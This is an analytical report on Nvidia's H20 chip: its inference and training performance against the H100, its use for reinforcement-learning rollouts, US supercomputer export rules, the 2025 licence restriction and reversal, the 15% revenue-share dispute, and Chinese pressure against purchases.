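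Nvidia also had a reason not to build a version with 104 blocks. If each block kept the same speed, the chip's total processing performance would be about 3,160, well over the 2,400 at which exporters had to notify the US government.

### When the H20 beats the H100

The H20 decodes small batches up to 20% faster than the H100, and its advantage is larger where its extra memory lets it hold more requests. But its slower prefill adds to the total time for a single user's request. With the 70-billion-weight model and both chips at peak speeds, the H20 takes about 0.4 milliseconds longer than the H100 for each prompt token and 3.4 milliseconds less for each token of the answer. The H20 therefore finishes first only if the prompt is less than about eight times as long as the answer.

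A reasoning model would take 88 seconds on the H20 and 105 on the H100 to answer a 1,000-token question with 5,000 tokens. Summarising a 20,000-token document in 500 tokens would take 18 seconds on the H20 and 12 on the H100. Rollouts, the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, often resemble the first example, though developers usually generate them in large batches.

The effect of long contexts on decode depends on the model's design. In Llama 3 70B, attention does about eight operations for each byte of cache it reads. At 128,000 tokens, reading the cache dominates, and the H20 keeps its lead however many requests fit in memory. DeepSeek's compact cache reverses this. Liao and colleagues put its attention at about 242 operations per byte with 16-bit numbers, a format in which the ridge point is 37 for the H20 and 295 for the H100. Computing speed therefore limits the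 H20, and the H100 would do the attention work more than five times as fast. Somala's argument that long contexts remain a memory problem even with DeepSeek's technique is true of the H100 but not of the H20.

Agents work through a task in many steps and send the model a long, growing history at each step. If the operator has kept the KV cache, the model only has to read what is new. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) found that prefill can then look much like decode. On an H100, the main matrix multiplications used 73–97% of the processors' capacity when the model read a prompt from scratch, and 8–11% in the smallest test with a cached prompt.

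Their test left at most 16 new tokens to read, however, and an agent that opens a file or runs a program may add thousands. Each new prompt token adds as much computation per weight read as another user in the batch, so the H20 reaches its computing limit at about 37 tokens. Caching helps mainly by reducing prefill. The 70-billion-weight model would take about 0.9 seconds to read 2,000 new tokens on one H20. If a 50,000-token history were not cached, rereading it would add at least 24 seconds, compared with 3.5 on an H100. The H20 is therefore a reasonable chip for agents if the operator has enough memory to keep their caches, and a poor one otherwise.

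Sparse attention, in which the model attends to only some earlier tokens, helps the H20 on balance. In Liu's calculation it cuts the time spent reading the cache from 9.2 milliseconds per step to 2.3, which removes some of the work that suits the H20's fast memory. But it also halves the arithmetic, at which the H20 is weaker, and doubles the batch size at which computing speed becomes the limit, from about 225 to about 450. It does not reduce the cache's size in memory, because any earlier token may be selected later. An operator with long contexts would still run short of memory, and the 141 GB version of the H20 would help with that more than a faster processor would.

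## Whether the H20 can be used to train frontier models

The H20 is poorly suited to pre-training, in which a model learns from a large collection of existing text, but well suited to the reinforcement learning that follows. Pre-training depends mostly on computing speed, so it takes about seven H20s to replace one H100. A company could still pre-train a large model on H20s, but it would need many more chips and far more electricity than with H100s. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text, which the H20 does well, and Chinese research groups have published several systems that use H20s for this stage.

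### How many H20s replace one H100

The H100's peak speed is 6.7 times the H20's for both 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. Matching the peak speed of one eight-chip H100 server would therefore take 54 H20s, which would need seven eight-chip servers.

Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, and published specifications usually give 400 watts for the H20. On those figures, the 6.7 H20s needed to match one H100's peak speed draw almost four times as much power. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses hourly rental prices of $5.28 for an H800, which computes as fast as an H100, and $1.85 for an H20. At those prices, renting H20s costs about 2.3 times as much for the same peak speed.

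The real gap could be wider. Yan and colleagues found that updating a model's weights cost 3.1 times as much per token on H20s as on H800s, which means one H800 did the work of about nine H20s. However, their servers exchanged data at only 5 GB/s, which is slow for a training cluster and probably hurt the larger group of H20s more. Other evidence suggests a narrower gap. In prefill, which resembles training, Ant Group's H20s reached more than twice the share of their peak speed that H100s did in a similar test. The ratio of 6.7 lies between these results, but nobody seems to have measured the gap in a large pre-training run.

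Using more chips also complicates the network. Developers usually give each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different share of the text, and after every step the groups combine their adjustments to the weights. With seven times as many chips, the operator has to buy far more network cards, cables and switches, and more parts will fail during the run. But each H20 has less data to send per second because it computes slowly, and its links within the server are more than twice as fast as the H800's. The amount of text in each step is a harder limit, because if the operator divides it among too many chips, each one has too little to do.

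### What a large fleet could train

Within that limit, an operator can make up for slow chips with numbers. The usual estimate of the arithmetic in a training run, which *UberWeb* (2026) applies to a range of open models, is:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

For a mixture-of-experts model, only the weights that each token passes through count. The length of the run follows from the number of chips:

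Time = training FLOP ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. Somala puts it at 30–50% in training. The table assumes 40% utilisation, 16-bit numbers and a 100-day run.

| Size of the training run | H20s needed | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6,800 | 1,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 20,000 | 2,900 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 195,000 | 29,000 |
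| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 million | 290,000 |

A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest runs have probably passed that level since. A 10²⁶ FLOP run on H20s would need about 78 megawatts for the chips alone, compared with 20 megawatts on H100s.

Nvidia made at least a million H20s in 2024, according to IFP. Together they have the computing speed of about 150,000 H100s, enough in theory for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three weeks. But they are spread across several companies and many buildings, and many of them are used to serve customers. IFP also describes an order for 1.3 million H20s, which three Chinese companies had placed by April 2025, as more than six times as large as Colossus, xAI's cluster of 200,000 chips in Memphis. The order does have more than six times as many chips, but its total training speed is about the same.

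A company could train a frontier model on H20s if it gathered enough of them in one place, but keeping up with the frontier would be harder. McGuire estimates that the computing power used in leading training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If that growth continues, a developer using only H20s would need about four times as many each year.

### The supercomputer end-use rule

Gathering H20s in one place could bring them under a separate US rule. An exporter may not supply a chip, even one below the ordinary export thresholds, if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it in a supercomputer in China. Under the regulations, being aware of a high probability of such use counts as knowing.

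The regulations define a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical peak of at least 200 petaflop/s in single precision (32-bit numbers), or 100 in double precision (64-bit), within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop/s is a thousand trillion operations per second.

The H20 has two speeds that might count as single precision. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, known as FP32, it does 44 trillion operations a second. With TF32, a format in which Nvidia's chips round 32-bit numbers to 19 bits before multiplying them, it does 74 trillion. The number of H20s that make a supercomputer is therefore either:

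200,000 ÷ 74 = 2,703 chips (TF32)

200,000 ÷ 44 = 4,546 chips (FP32)

IFP uses TF32, which gives the often-cited figure of about 2,700. Plain FP32 fits the words "single-precision (32-bit)" at least as well.

The choice between TF32 and FP32 matters even more for other chips. IFP says DeepSeek probably broke the same rule with the cluster of 2,048 H800s that trained its V3 model. The cluster had a combined speed of about 1,000 petaflop/s in TF32, five times the limit, but only about 137 in FP32, well below it.

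IFP also calculated that 2,703 H20s would take up about 15,300 cubic feet, assuming 338 servers in 85 racks, arranged in two rows with the usual aisles. By the same method, 4,546 chips would take up about 25,500 cubic feet. Both are within the volume limit, but the result depends on IFP's assumption of four servers per rack. With only one server per rack, 2,703 chips would take up roughly 60,000 cubic feet, and the cluster would no longer count as a supercomputer.

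### The case of Hunyuan-Large

IFP's main example of a probable breach is Tencent, which released the model Hunyuan-Large in November 2024. The model has 389 billion weights and uses 52 billion of them for each token, according to Tencent's Hugging Face page for it, *Hunyuan Large*.

The evidence that Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s is weak. IFP cites Tencent's code repository, which mentions H20s, but acknowledges that the instructions there cover only fine-tuning, a short round of further training that adapts a finished model. Fine-tuning needs far fewer chips than pre-training. Tencent Cloud recommends 64 for fine-tuning all of the model's weights and eight for a method that takes less compute, and it identifies the chip only by a product code. Tencent's page for the model does not name the training hardware. IFP also cites an independent analysis as confirmation, but Tencent had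 been using H800s since 2023 and could have pre-trained the model on those.

IFP then asks how long the training would have taken if Tencent had used H20s and stayed below the limit. It takes a reported figure of 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 2,700 chips and a utilisation of 40–90%, and concludes that the run would have lasted four to nine months, probably closer to nine. The formula confirms this. At 148 trillion operations a second each, 2,703 chips would need 101 days at full speed, which becomes 113 days at 90% utilisation and 253 at 40%. (A footnote in the same document gives 67 to 151 days, which matches the 4,546 chips allowed under FP32.)

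The training compute figure is also uncertain. Tencent says it trained the model on about 7 trillion tokens, for which the standard formula gives 6 × 52 billion × 7 trillion, or 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The higher figure would mean 9.6 operations per weight and token instead of 6, so it probably includes work that the standard formula leaves out, such as attention over long texts. Somala's utilisation range of 30–50% gives the following possible lengths for the run.

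| Training FLOP | Just under 2,703 H20s | Just under 4,546 H20s |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 203–338 days | 120–201 days |
| 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 126–211 days | 75–125 days |

H20s went into mass production in the second quarter of 2024, so Tencent had at most about seven months to use them before the release. The longest times in the table exceed that period, while the shortest fit easily within it. IFP's argument holds if Tencent pre-trained the model on H20s, TF32 is the right measure, and the higher FLOP figure is correct. If any of these assumptions is wrong, Tencent could have stayed within the limit.

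### What would show a breach

The size of the Chinese orders is better evidence that someone built a supercomputer. IFP calculates that the buyers of 1.3 million H20s would have to divide them among at least 494 clusters to keep each one below 2,703 chips, and companies rarely build that way because large clusters are more efficient. But this is not evidence of any particular cluster, and IFP argued for stopping the sale based on what the buyers were likely to do. When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, it also cited a risk that the chips would be used in a supercomputer.

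An investigator trying to prove a breach would need to know how many chips are at one site, how they are laid out and how they are connected. The connections matter because the definition refers to a "system", and an official note describes a typical supercomputer as having thousands of closely coupled cores. A hall with 3,000 H20s might contain nearly 190 separate groups of 16, each running its own copy of a model for customers. Together the chips exceed 200 petaflop/s in TF32, but it is unclear whether they form one system. Using them all for a single pre-training run would make them one system, because they would have to work together. A case against Nvidia would also need evidence that the company knew of the intended use or ignored obvious signs of it.

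### One cycle of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses chips very differently from pre-training. Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at mathematics. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *StreamRL*, describe the cycle that the developer's machines repeat:

1. The model receives a batch of problems and generates rollouts, its attempts at solving them.
2. A program checks the answers, or another model judges them, and each attempt gets a score.
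3. The machines adjust the weights so that successful attempts become more likely, and send the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts.

Rollouts in this kind of task are mostly decode. A problem may be a few hundred tokens long, while the longest answers in Zhong and colleagues' tests ran to 20,000. The chips can process all of these tokens in parallel during the update, as in pre-training.

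Learning from a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, roughly six operations per weight instead of two. But generation usually takes longer because the processors spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed both steps on 32 H800s while training a small model to fix software. Generation took 54% of the time and learning took 23%. Setting up the environments in which the model ran its code took most of the rest.

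Rollouts also vary greatly in length, so towards the end of each batch only a few very long ones are still running. The H20 handles such small batches well.

### Rollouts on H20s and updates on H800s

Generating rollouts and updating weights suit different chips, so several groups have divided the two jobs between H20s and H800s. The main difficulty is that one set of chips may sit idle waiting for the other. The usual remedy is to let generation continue with slightly outdated weights while the update runs. Zhong and colleagues found that a model with 32 billion weights learned almost as well from rollouts generated with weights one step old as from those generated with current weights.

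| Study | Chips for rollouts | Chips for updates | Weights in the model | Gain over using only H800s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 32 H20s | H800s in another data centre | 7 billion | 23–31% more output per unit of hardware cost |
| Yan and colleagues | H20s | H800s | 1.5–14 billion | 31–50% more output for the same budget |
| Gao and colleagues | 24 H20s and 64 H800s | 32 H800s | 8–32 billion | 12–37% more speed at about the same cost |

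These gains come more from the H20's price than its speed. In Yan and colleagues' tests, generation was 2.7 times cheaper on H20s than on H800s, but an H20 also cost 2.85 times less to rent, so each one produced about 5% fewer tokens than an H800. Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s on mathematics problems. The H20s finished in 49–79% of the time the H800s took, so each H20 worked at 42–68% of an H800's speed.

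For a Chinese developer that cannot buy more H800s, the number of H800s needed matters more than the rent. Yan and colleagues matched the output of 24 H800s with a mixed cluster of 32 chips. The cluster's hourly cost of $86.64 corresponds to eight H800s and 24 H20s, so using the H20s would free 16 H800s for other work.

A developer could also use only H20s. When Yan and colleagues tried this, the updates took so long that their mixed clusters produced 2.3 to 2.8 times as much for the same money.

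### Agents and distance

The H20 does worse when the model is learning to act as an agent. Gao and colleagues used a game called FrozenLake, in which the model makes many short moves and reads the new state after each one. This involves much more prefill. Two H800s finished in as little as 53% of the time six H20s needed, which makes an H800 more than five times as fast as an H20. Across a mixture of tasks, using only H20s for rollouts was slower than using only H800s at the same cost.

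Their system therefore sends each type of task to the chip that suits it. It can also split a single rollout, with H800s reading the input and H20s writing the output. Compared with running both stages on the same chips, this made rollouts 3–5% faster for a dense model with 32 billion weights and 11–21% faster for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. As developers train more agents, they will probably need more fast chips for rollouts than the early work on mathematics suggested.

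Distance between the two kinds of chip is less of a problem. In pre-training, all the chips exchange data at every step, which makes it hard to spread a run over several sites. The chips that generate rollouts can work independently and need new weights only occasionally. Zhong and colleagues linked their two data centres at 80 gigabits per second and report that sending a model with 72 billion weights took less than 10 seconds, under 2% of the cycle. (At that speed, the weights must have been in 8-bit form.) With a slower link of 1.5 gigabytes (12 gigabits) per second, Yan and colleagues spent about 14% of their time on transfers.

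The supercomputer rule is a weaker limit on reinforcement learning because rollouts for one model can be generated at separate sites. A developer could put 2,000 H20s in each of ten buildings, below the limit by either count, and use all of them to generate rollouts for the same model. Somala reports that many of China's advertised clusters of 10,000 chips are really scattered collections, which are poor for pre-training but would work for generating rollouts.

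Other chips can generate rollouts too. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, added two cheaper accelerators to a pool of H800s: the A910X, with 1.9 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and the BI-V150, with 0.8 TB/s. Their scheduler gives large batches of short rollouts to the cheaper chips and moves long ones to chips with more bandwidth. It raised output by up to 48% over the best existing method on the same kind of mixed hardware. High bandwidth was most useful for finishing long rollouts quickly, and the H20 has more bandwidth than any of these three chips.

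### Synthetic data

Inference can also contribute to pre-training, because a model can write text for another model to learn from. Somala describes a loop in which reasoning models produce worked solutions, developers train a base model on them, and the improved base model becomes a better reasoning model.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of H20s generating synthetic training data, but Ant Group's results allow a rough estimate. Tencent has said that about 1.5 trillion of Hunyuan-Large's training tokens were synthetic. At Ant Group's best rate of 714 tokens a second per chip with DeepSeek-R1, 1,000 H20s could generate that many tokens in 24 days, with additional chips for prefill. Pre-training a model of Hunyuan-Large's size in 100 days takes nearly seven times as many H20s. Since no user is waiting for the output, a developer could also generate the data at night on chips that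 serve customers during the day.

### How much of a training system H20s could supply

In the published mixed clusters, H20s are fully part of the training system, because the weights cannot improve without the rollouts. It is harder to judge how much of a large system could consist of H20s. Gao and colleagues describe a week-long run at Alibaba on more than 3,000 chips, which trained a model with hundreds of billions of weights for the company's coding product, Qoder. The run used five chips to generate rollouts for every one that updated the weights, and the updating chips still spent much of their time waiting for rollouts.

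Gao and colleagues do not say which chips Alibaba used. If a developer with only H800s needed the same ratio, moving all the generation to H20s would let it use six times as many H800s for updates. Based on their mathematics results, it would need about 7 to 12 H20s for each of those H800s, and more for agents. The controlled comparisons with H20s used models of at most 32 billion weights, so the gains at frontier scale could be quite different. The developer would also need a pre-trained model to start from. It could train one on its H800s, build one slowly with a very large number of H20s, or download one if another company had released it.

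## How Washington restricted the H20 and then reversed itself

The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, citing the risk that Chinese buyers would use it to build supercomputers. Three months later it promised to grant licences for sales to China, but Nvidia sold only about $60 million worth of H20s under them, compared with $4.6 billion worth in the quarter when the restriction began. Nvidia never paid the government the 15% share of revenue that President Trump had announced.

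### How an is-informed letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually changes export controls by issuing a rule. It published the October 2023 thresholds in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and asked for comments. Anyone could check a chip against the thresholds, which is how Nvidia came to design the H20.

An is-informed letter is a private notice in which BIS tells one company that a particular product now needs a licence, even if the published rules don't require one. The export regulations allow this when BIS sees an unacceptable risk that an item will be used for certain purposes, including in a supercomputer in China. The requirement takes effect as soon as BIS notifies the company. BIS does not have to publish the letter, invite comments or set a threshold that other companies can look up.

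BIS had also sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, shortly before the October rule applied the same kind of restriction to all companies (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). A lawyer quoted in that report complained that letters treat companies unequally, because the products they cover do not appear on the public control list. A competitor with a similar chip can keep selling until it gets a letter too. The rule soon ended that unequal treatment in 2022, but BIS published no rule to go with the H20 letter in April 2025.

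Unlike a ban, the licence requirement let Nvidia apply to sell the H20 to China, but the company could ship nothing while it waited, and BIS had given no sign that it would approve any sales. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report from the day Nvidia disclosed the restriction, said it was unclear whether the government would grant any licences. Nvidia had also built the H20 specifically for China, and few customers elsewhere had a reason to buy such a slow chip.

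The same arrangement is easy to undo. Officials only had to start approving applications to lift the ban, whereas a ban written into a rule would have required BIS to amend the rule.

### April 2025

The restriction had been in preparation for months when NPR reported on 9 April that the White House had shelved it. *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) cited two people with knowledge of the plan, who said the controls had been ready to take effect as early as that week. They said the White House changed course after Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Florida club. One of them said Nvidia had promised new investment in American AI data centres.

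On the same day, the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed both notices on 15 April in an 8-K, the form US companies use to report important events to investors. For the six days before that disclosure, the best public information was that the H20 would not be restricted.

The sources may have described a real pause that ended within days, or they may not have known about the final decision. The second notice suggests that, when the government sent the first, it may not have decided how long the requirement would last. Promises of investment did not prevent the restriction at that point. On 14 April, the day of the second notice, Nvidia announced plans to produce up to $500 billion worth of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years.

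A third source told Feng and Allyn that a shortage of staff at BIS had slowed work on the controls. The agency had lost senior people in February, including its most experienced export control official. A letter takes much less work than a rule, which may be one reason BIS chose it.

### What the letter covered

The requirement applied to the H20 and to "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", wording Nvidia has repeated in its filings since. It covered exports to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, to other countries under US arms embargoes, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in any of those countries.

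This was a large change from the 2023 thresholds, which did not count memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia could not avoid the new requirement by making the H20's processor even slower. It would have had to give up the fast memory and fast links that made the chip worth buying. It is unclear from the outside whether "combination thereof" would cover a chip with slightly slower memory and slightly faster links than the H20. A published rule would have had to give a formula.

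The government's stated reason doesn't fit this wording well. According to the 8-K, the reason was the risk that the chips would be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China. But the regulations' definition of a supercomputer doesn't include memory bandwidth. If supercomputers had been the only concern, a limit on speed or on the number of chips per site would have been the natural choice. A limit on bandwidth makes more sense as a way to restrict inference.

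The stated reason also follows the wording of the regulation that lets BIS send such letters over supercomputers. BIS needed a ground the regulations recognise, and the chip's strength at running models was not an obvious one. The supercomputer risk may therefore have been a real worry, the most convenient legal basis, or both. It is difficult to tell without the letter itself, because Nvidia's summary of it is brief.

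### The cost to Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia warned in the 8-K of charges of up to about $5.5 billion. It no longer expected to recover the money it had spent on H20s and parts in stock, or had committed to spend on more from suppliers. In May, Nvidia (2025) recorded a smaller charge of $4.5 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April. Colette Kress, then its chief financial officer, said the company had been able to reuse some of the materials.

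The lost sales were larger than the write-down. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and it could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. Chinese companies had seen the restriction coming and tried to stock up. Feng and Allyn cite a report in The Information that these companies bought $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025. That is far more than Nvidia's accounts show it delivering, so the figure probably reflects largely orders rather than deliveries.

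Nvidia could absorb all this. The charge was about a tenth of one quarter's revenue, and the company still made an operating profit of $130 billion for the full year, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*.

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, faced the same requirement for its MI308. AMD (2025) told investors that it expected to apply for licences but might not get any, and that it might have to write off up to about $800 million. The charge came to about that much, again about a tenth of a quarter's revenue, but AMD had much less profit to cover it. AMD (2025) reported an operating loss of $134 million for the second quarter, which would have been a profit of roughly $670 million without the restriction.

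### The July reversal

In mid-July 2025, after Huang met Trump in Washington, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the government "has assured NVIDIA that licenses will be granted". The licence requirement stayed in place, but officials now meant to decide the applications differently.

Washington granted the first licences in August. Fortune (2025) dated them to July, but Nvidia's filings consistently give the later date and are the better source.

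Officials gave several reasons for the change, including two from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 15 July. "You want to sell the Chinese enough that their developers get addicted" to American technology, he said on CNBC, as quoted in *Lutnick* (Rabello, 2025). He added that the H20 was only about the fourth-best chip the United States had. He also linked the renewed sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets, according to Newsio, which carried CNBC's report.

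Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also linked the H20 to the trade talks, calling it a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in Geneva and London. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that without the H20, Huawei would have the Chinese market to itself. Trump gave a fourth explanation on 11 August, calling the chip "obsolete" and saying that China already had an equivalent.

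Some of these accounts are compatible. Lutnick and Sacks were roughly claiming that the H20 was well behind the best American chips but still better than most of what Chinese companies could buy at home, and both can be true. Whether such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia is a separate question. Trump's account is harder to reconcile with theirs. If China already had an equivalent chip, its developers had little reason to become addicted to the H20, and Beijing had little reason to give up magnets for it.

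Treating the H20 as a concession causes another problem, because a government makes a concession when it gives up something it would rather keep. Lutnick and Sacks thought selling the chip helped the United States anyway, which left nothing to concede. Bessent thought the restriction had value because China wanted it gone. An official could hold both views, wanting to sell the chip and to get something in return, but then the April restriction looks more like a bargaining position than a security measure.

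None of these reasons addresses the government's concern in April that H20s might end up in Chinese supercomputers. That risk remained in July unless the licences came with conditions that someone could check. When two House committees interviewed Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, in December 2026, he gave little reason for confidence that anyone could. He said that Nvidia had limited visibility into how Chinese customers used its products and did not know where all its export-controlled chips were, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026).

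### The link to rare earths

Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets and other products, and China controls most of the world's supply. After China suspended shipments to the United States in 2025, American carmakers, arms manufacturers and electronics companies risked running short. The two governments reached a truce in Geneva in May, but by June American officials were accusing Beijing of holding back minerals it had agreed to release, as Fortune (2025) reported before the next round of talks in London.

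The timing is consistent with Bessent's account. The London talks in June centred on minerals, and the H20 reversal followed about a month later. Two cabinet members also made the connection without much prompting from critics.

The evidence from June is weaker. In Wccftech's *US-China Trade Deal "Signed and Sealed," Says Lutnick*, a White House official explains an understanding on faster rare-earth shipments but mentions nothing the United States had agreed to do in return. The chip may not yet have been part of the bargain, or the White House may have preferred not to talk about it. Beijing's later behaviour also counts somewhat against a straightforward swap, because the Chinese government soon began discouraging its companies from buying the chip. It may still have wanted the restriction lifted for other reasons, such as the precedent.

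Washington probably treated the H20 as one of several items under negotiation and found it easy to concede because Nvidia was also asking for sales to resume. No published text sets out an exchange of H20s for magnets.

### The 15% arrangement

In August 2025 the administration made Nvidia's H20 sales to China conditional on a share of the revenue. Trump said he had asked Huang for 20% and that Huang had talked him down to 15%. AMD was to pay the same share on the MI308. Bessent suggested the arrangement could be a model for other industries.

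Press reports generally described this as an agreement, and *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) still does. (The 50% in that title concerned the later H200 chip, for which the two sides settled on 25%.) Nvidia described it more carefully. In a filing that Capital Brief quoted in late August, it wrote that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15%, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia also warned investors that a request for a share of revenue could lead to litigation.

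At that point Kress thought Nvidia might sell between $2 billion and $5 billion worth of H20s in the next quarter if the political obstacles cleared, which would have made the government's share $300 million to $750 million. The obstacles did not clear. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia put its total revenue under the August licences at about $60 million, on which 15% would be $9 million. (A filing from the following summer goes further and states that Nvidia was "unable to sell our H20 inventory". With sales this small, the two statements differ less than they seem to.)

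Nvidia did not pay even the $9 million. Teter told the House committees under oath that the company had shipped very little and paid nothing on it. According to *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026), he also said he had told the administration that Nvidia would not pay, because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing".

Teter's account differs considerably from the deal Trump described. Teter had an interest in presenting Nvidia as law-abiding, and Huang may well have said something more accommodating to the president in person. But the documents support Teter on the main points. Nvidia was already calling the payment an expectation in August 2025, and the government issued licences without first creating a way to collect the money.

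### The legal objections

One of the two legal reasons Teter gave was that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most of BIS's powers, forbids charging a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application.

The administration could reply that the 15% was a condition of the licence and unrelated to the cost of considering the application. Under that reading, the ban on fees would prevent very little, because an agency could charge any amount as long as it collected the money after approval. Trump also weakened this argument by describing the payment as what he wanted in return for approving the sales.

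Teter's other reason was the Constitution's rule that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State," which the Supreme Court has read strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the government defended a charge of 0.125% of the value of cargo using American ports as a fee for port services. The court unanimously held that the charge was a tax when applied to exports, because a cargo's value is a poor measure of how much a shipper uses a port. A charge of 15% of revenue is much larger and has the same weakness, and it is not clear what service Nvidia would have been paying for.

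There are two possible answers to this. The first is that Nvidia would have paid voluntarily, under an agreement, and a voluntary payment is not a tax. That is not very convincing, because Nvidia cannot sell the chip without the government's permission. The better answer is that Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and an H20 can go from there to China without entering the United States. A government lawyer could argue that such a chip is not exported "from any State", so the clause does not protect it. The ban on licence fees would still apply, because Nvidia needs a US licence wherever the shipment starts.

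The administration made neither argument in detail. On 12 August, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics. No regulation had followed when Fortune reported on Nvidia's results two weeks later, and Teter's testimony suggests that none ever did.

No court has ruled on the arrangement, and it would have been hard to bring a case. Nvidia was the obvious plaintiff, but it wanted the licences and had paid nothing it could seek to recover. Opponents of the sales would have struggled to show that a payment by Nvidia harmed them. When the government later wanted a share of H200 sales, it routed the chips through the United States and charged a 25% import tariff, which suggests that officials had noticed the legal problem with charging for exports.

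### The response in Congress

In February 2025, before Washington restricted the H20, Democrat Elizabeth Warren and Republican Josh Hawley jointly called for export controls on the chip. A few weeks earlier, the success of DeepSeek's model had drawn attention to what Chinese developers could do with Nvidia's chips.

The July reversal also drew objections from both sides. S&P Global (2025) reported within days that lawmakers, including John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, were asking Trump to reconsider. Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick that the Commerce Department had been right to restrict the chip and should keep the restriction. He thought H20s would help China train models for its military and for censorship, so he did not accept that selling an inference chip would leave controls on training intact.

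Critics also objected to the 15% arrangement on principle. "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either," said Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the same committee, in remarks that Cameron quotes. Moolenaar worried about the precedent, because a government that earns money from licences has a reason to grant them. A payment does not make a dangerous chip safer. The objection also holds if the H20 is safe to sell, because the licence requirement is then hard to justify.

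Support for the sales was much quieter, and the public case for them came mainly from the administration and Nvidia. Support in Congress is easier to infer from a measure it did not pass, the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate included in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. The act would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. Nvidia opposed it, arguing that it would limit the administration's ability to change export rules and could let private parties overturn licensing decisions. Congressional leaders left it out of the final bill in December. This preserved the administration's discretion over chip exports, though a member could support the omission without having any view on the H20.

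Moolenaar and Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, later investigated Nvidia's sales to China. Their committees questioned Huang and Teter in the first days of December 2026, by which time the debate was mostly about the H200. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, said that Huang's answers showed how far the administration had "put U.S. national security up for sale".

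## How Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20

The Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the H20 even before Washington restricted the chip, and it pushed harder after Washington agreed to license sales in July 2025. No Chinese agency seems to have published an order against buying it, but officials publicly questioned the chip's security and privately told large companies to hold back on purchases. Nvidia sold very few H20s in China after that. Beijing also blocked the more powerful H200 but later let in small batches, and this difference in treatment gives some idea of Beijing's aims.

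### Official statements and private instructions

Four agencies applied most of the pressure on Chinese companies not to buy the H20. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data security. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the government's main economic planner, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees manufacturing and telecoms. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces competition law.

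| Date | Agency | Measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | NDRC and others | Plan for more energy-efficient data centres | Official document |
| September 2024 | Unnamed regulators | Guidance steering AI companies away from the H20 | Unnamed sources |
| 31 July 2025 | CAC | Summons of Nvidia over the H20's security | Official statement |
| July and August 2025 | CAC, NDRC, MIIT | Instructions to companies to avoid the H20 | Unnamed sources |
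| September 2025 | SAMR | Finding that Nvidia broke antitrust law | Official statement |
| September 2025 | CAC | Instruction to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D | Unnamed sources |
| Autumn 2025 | Customs | Checks for Nvidia chips at ports | Unnamed sources |
| 2026 | NDRC | Case-by-case approval of H200 purchases | Press reports |

The private instructions probably hurt sales most, and they are the hardest to confirm. Chinese regulators often use "window guidance", in which an official tells a company what the government wants without issuing a rule. The company usually complies because it needs the same agencies' goodwill on other matters.

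### The energy-efficiency standard

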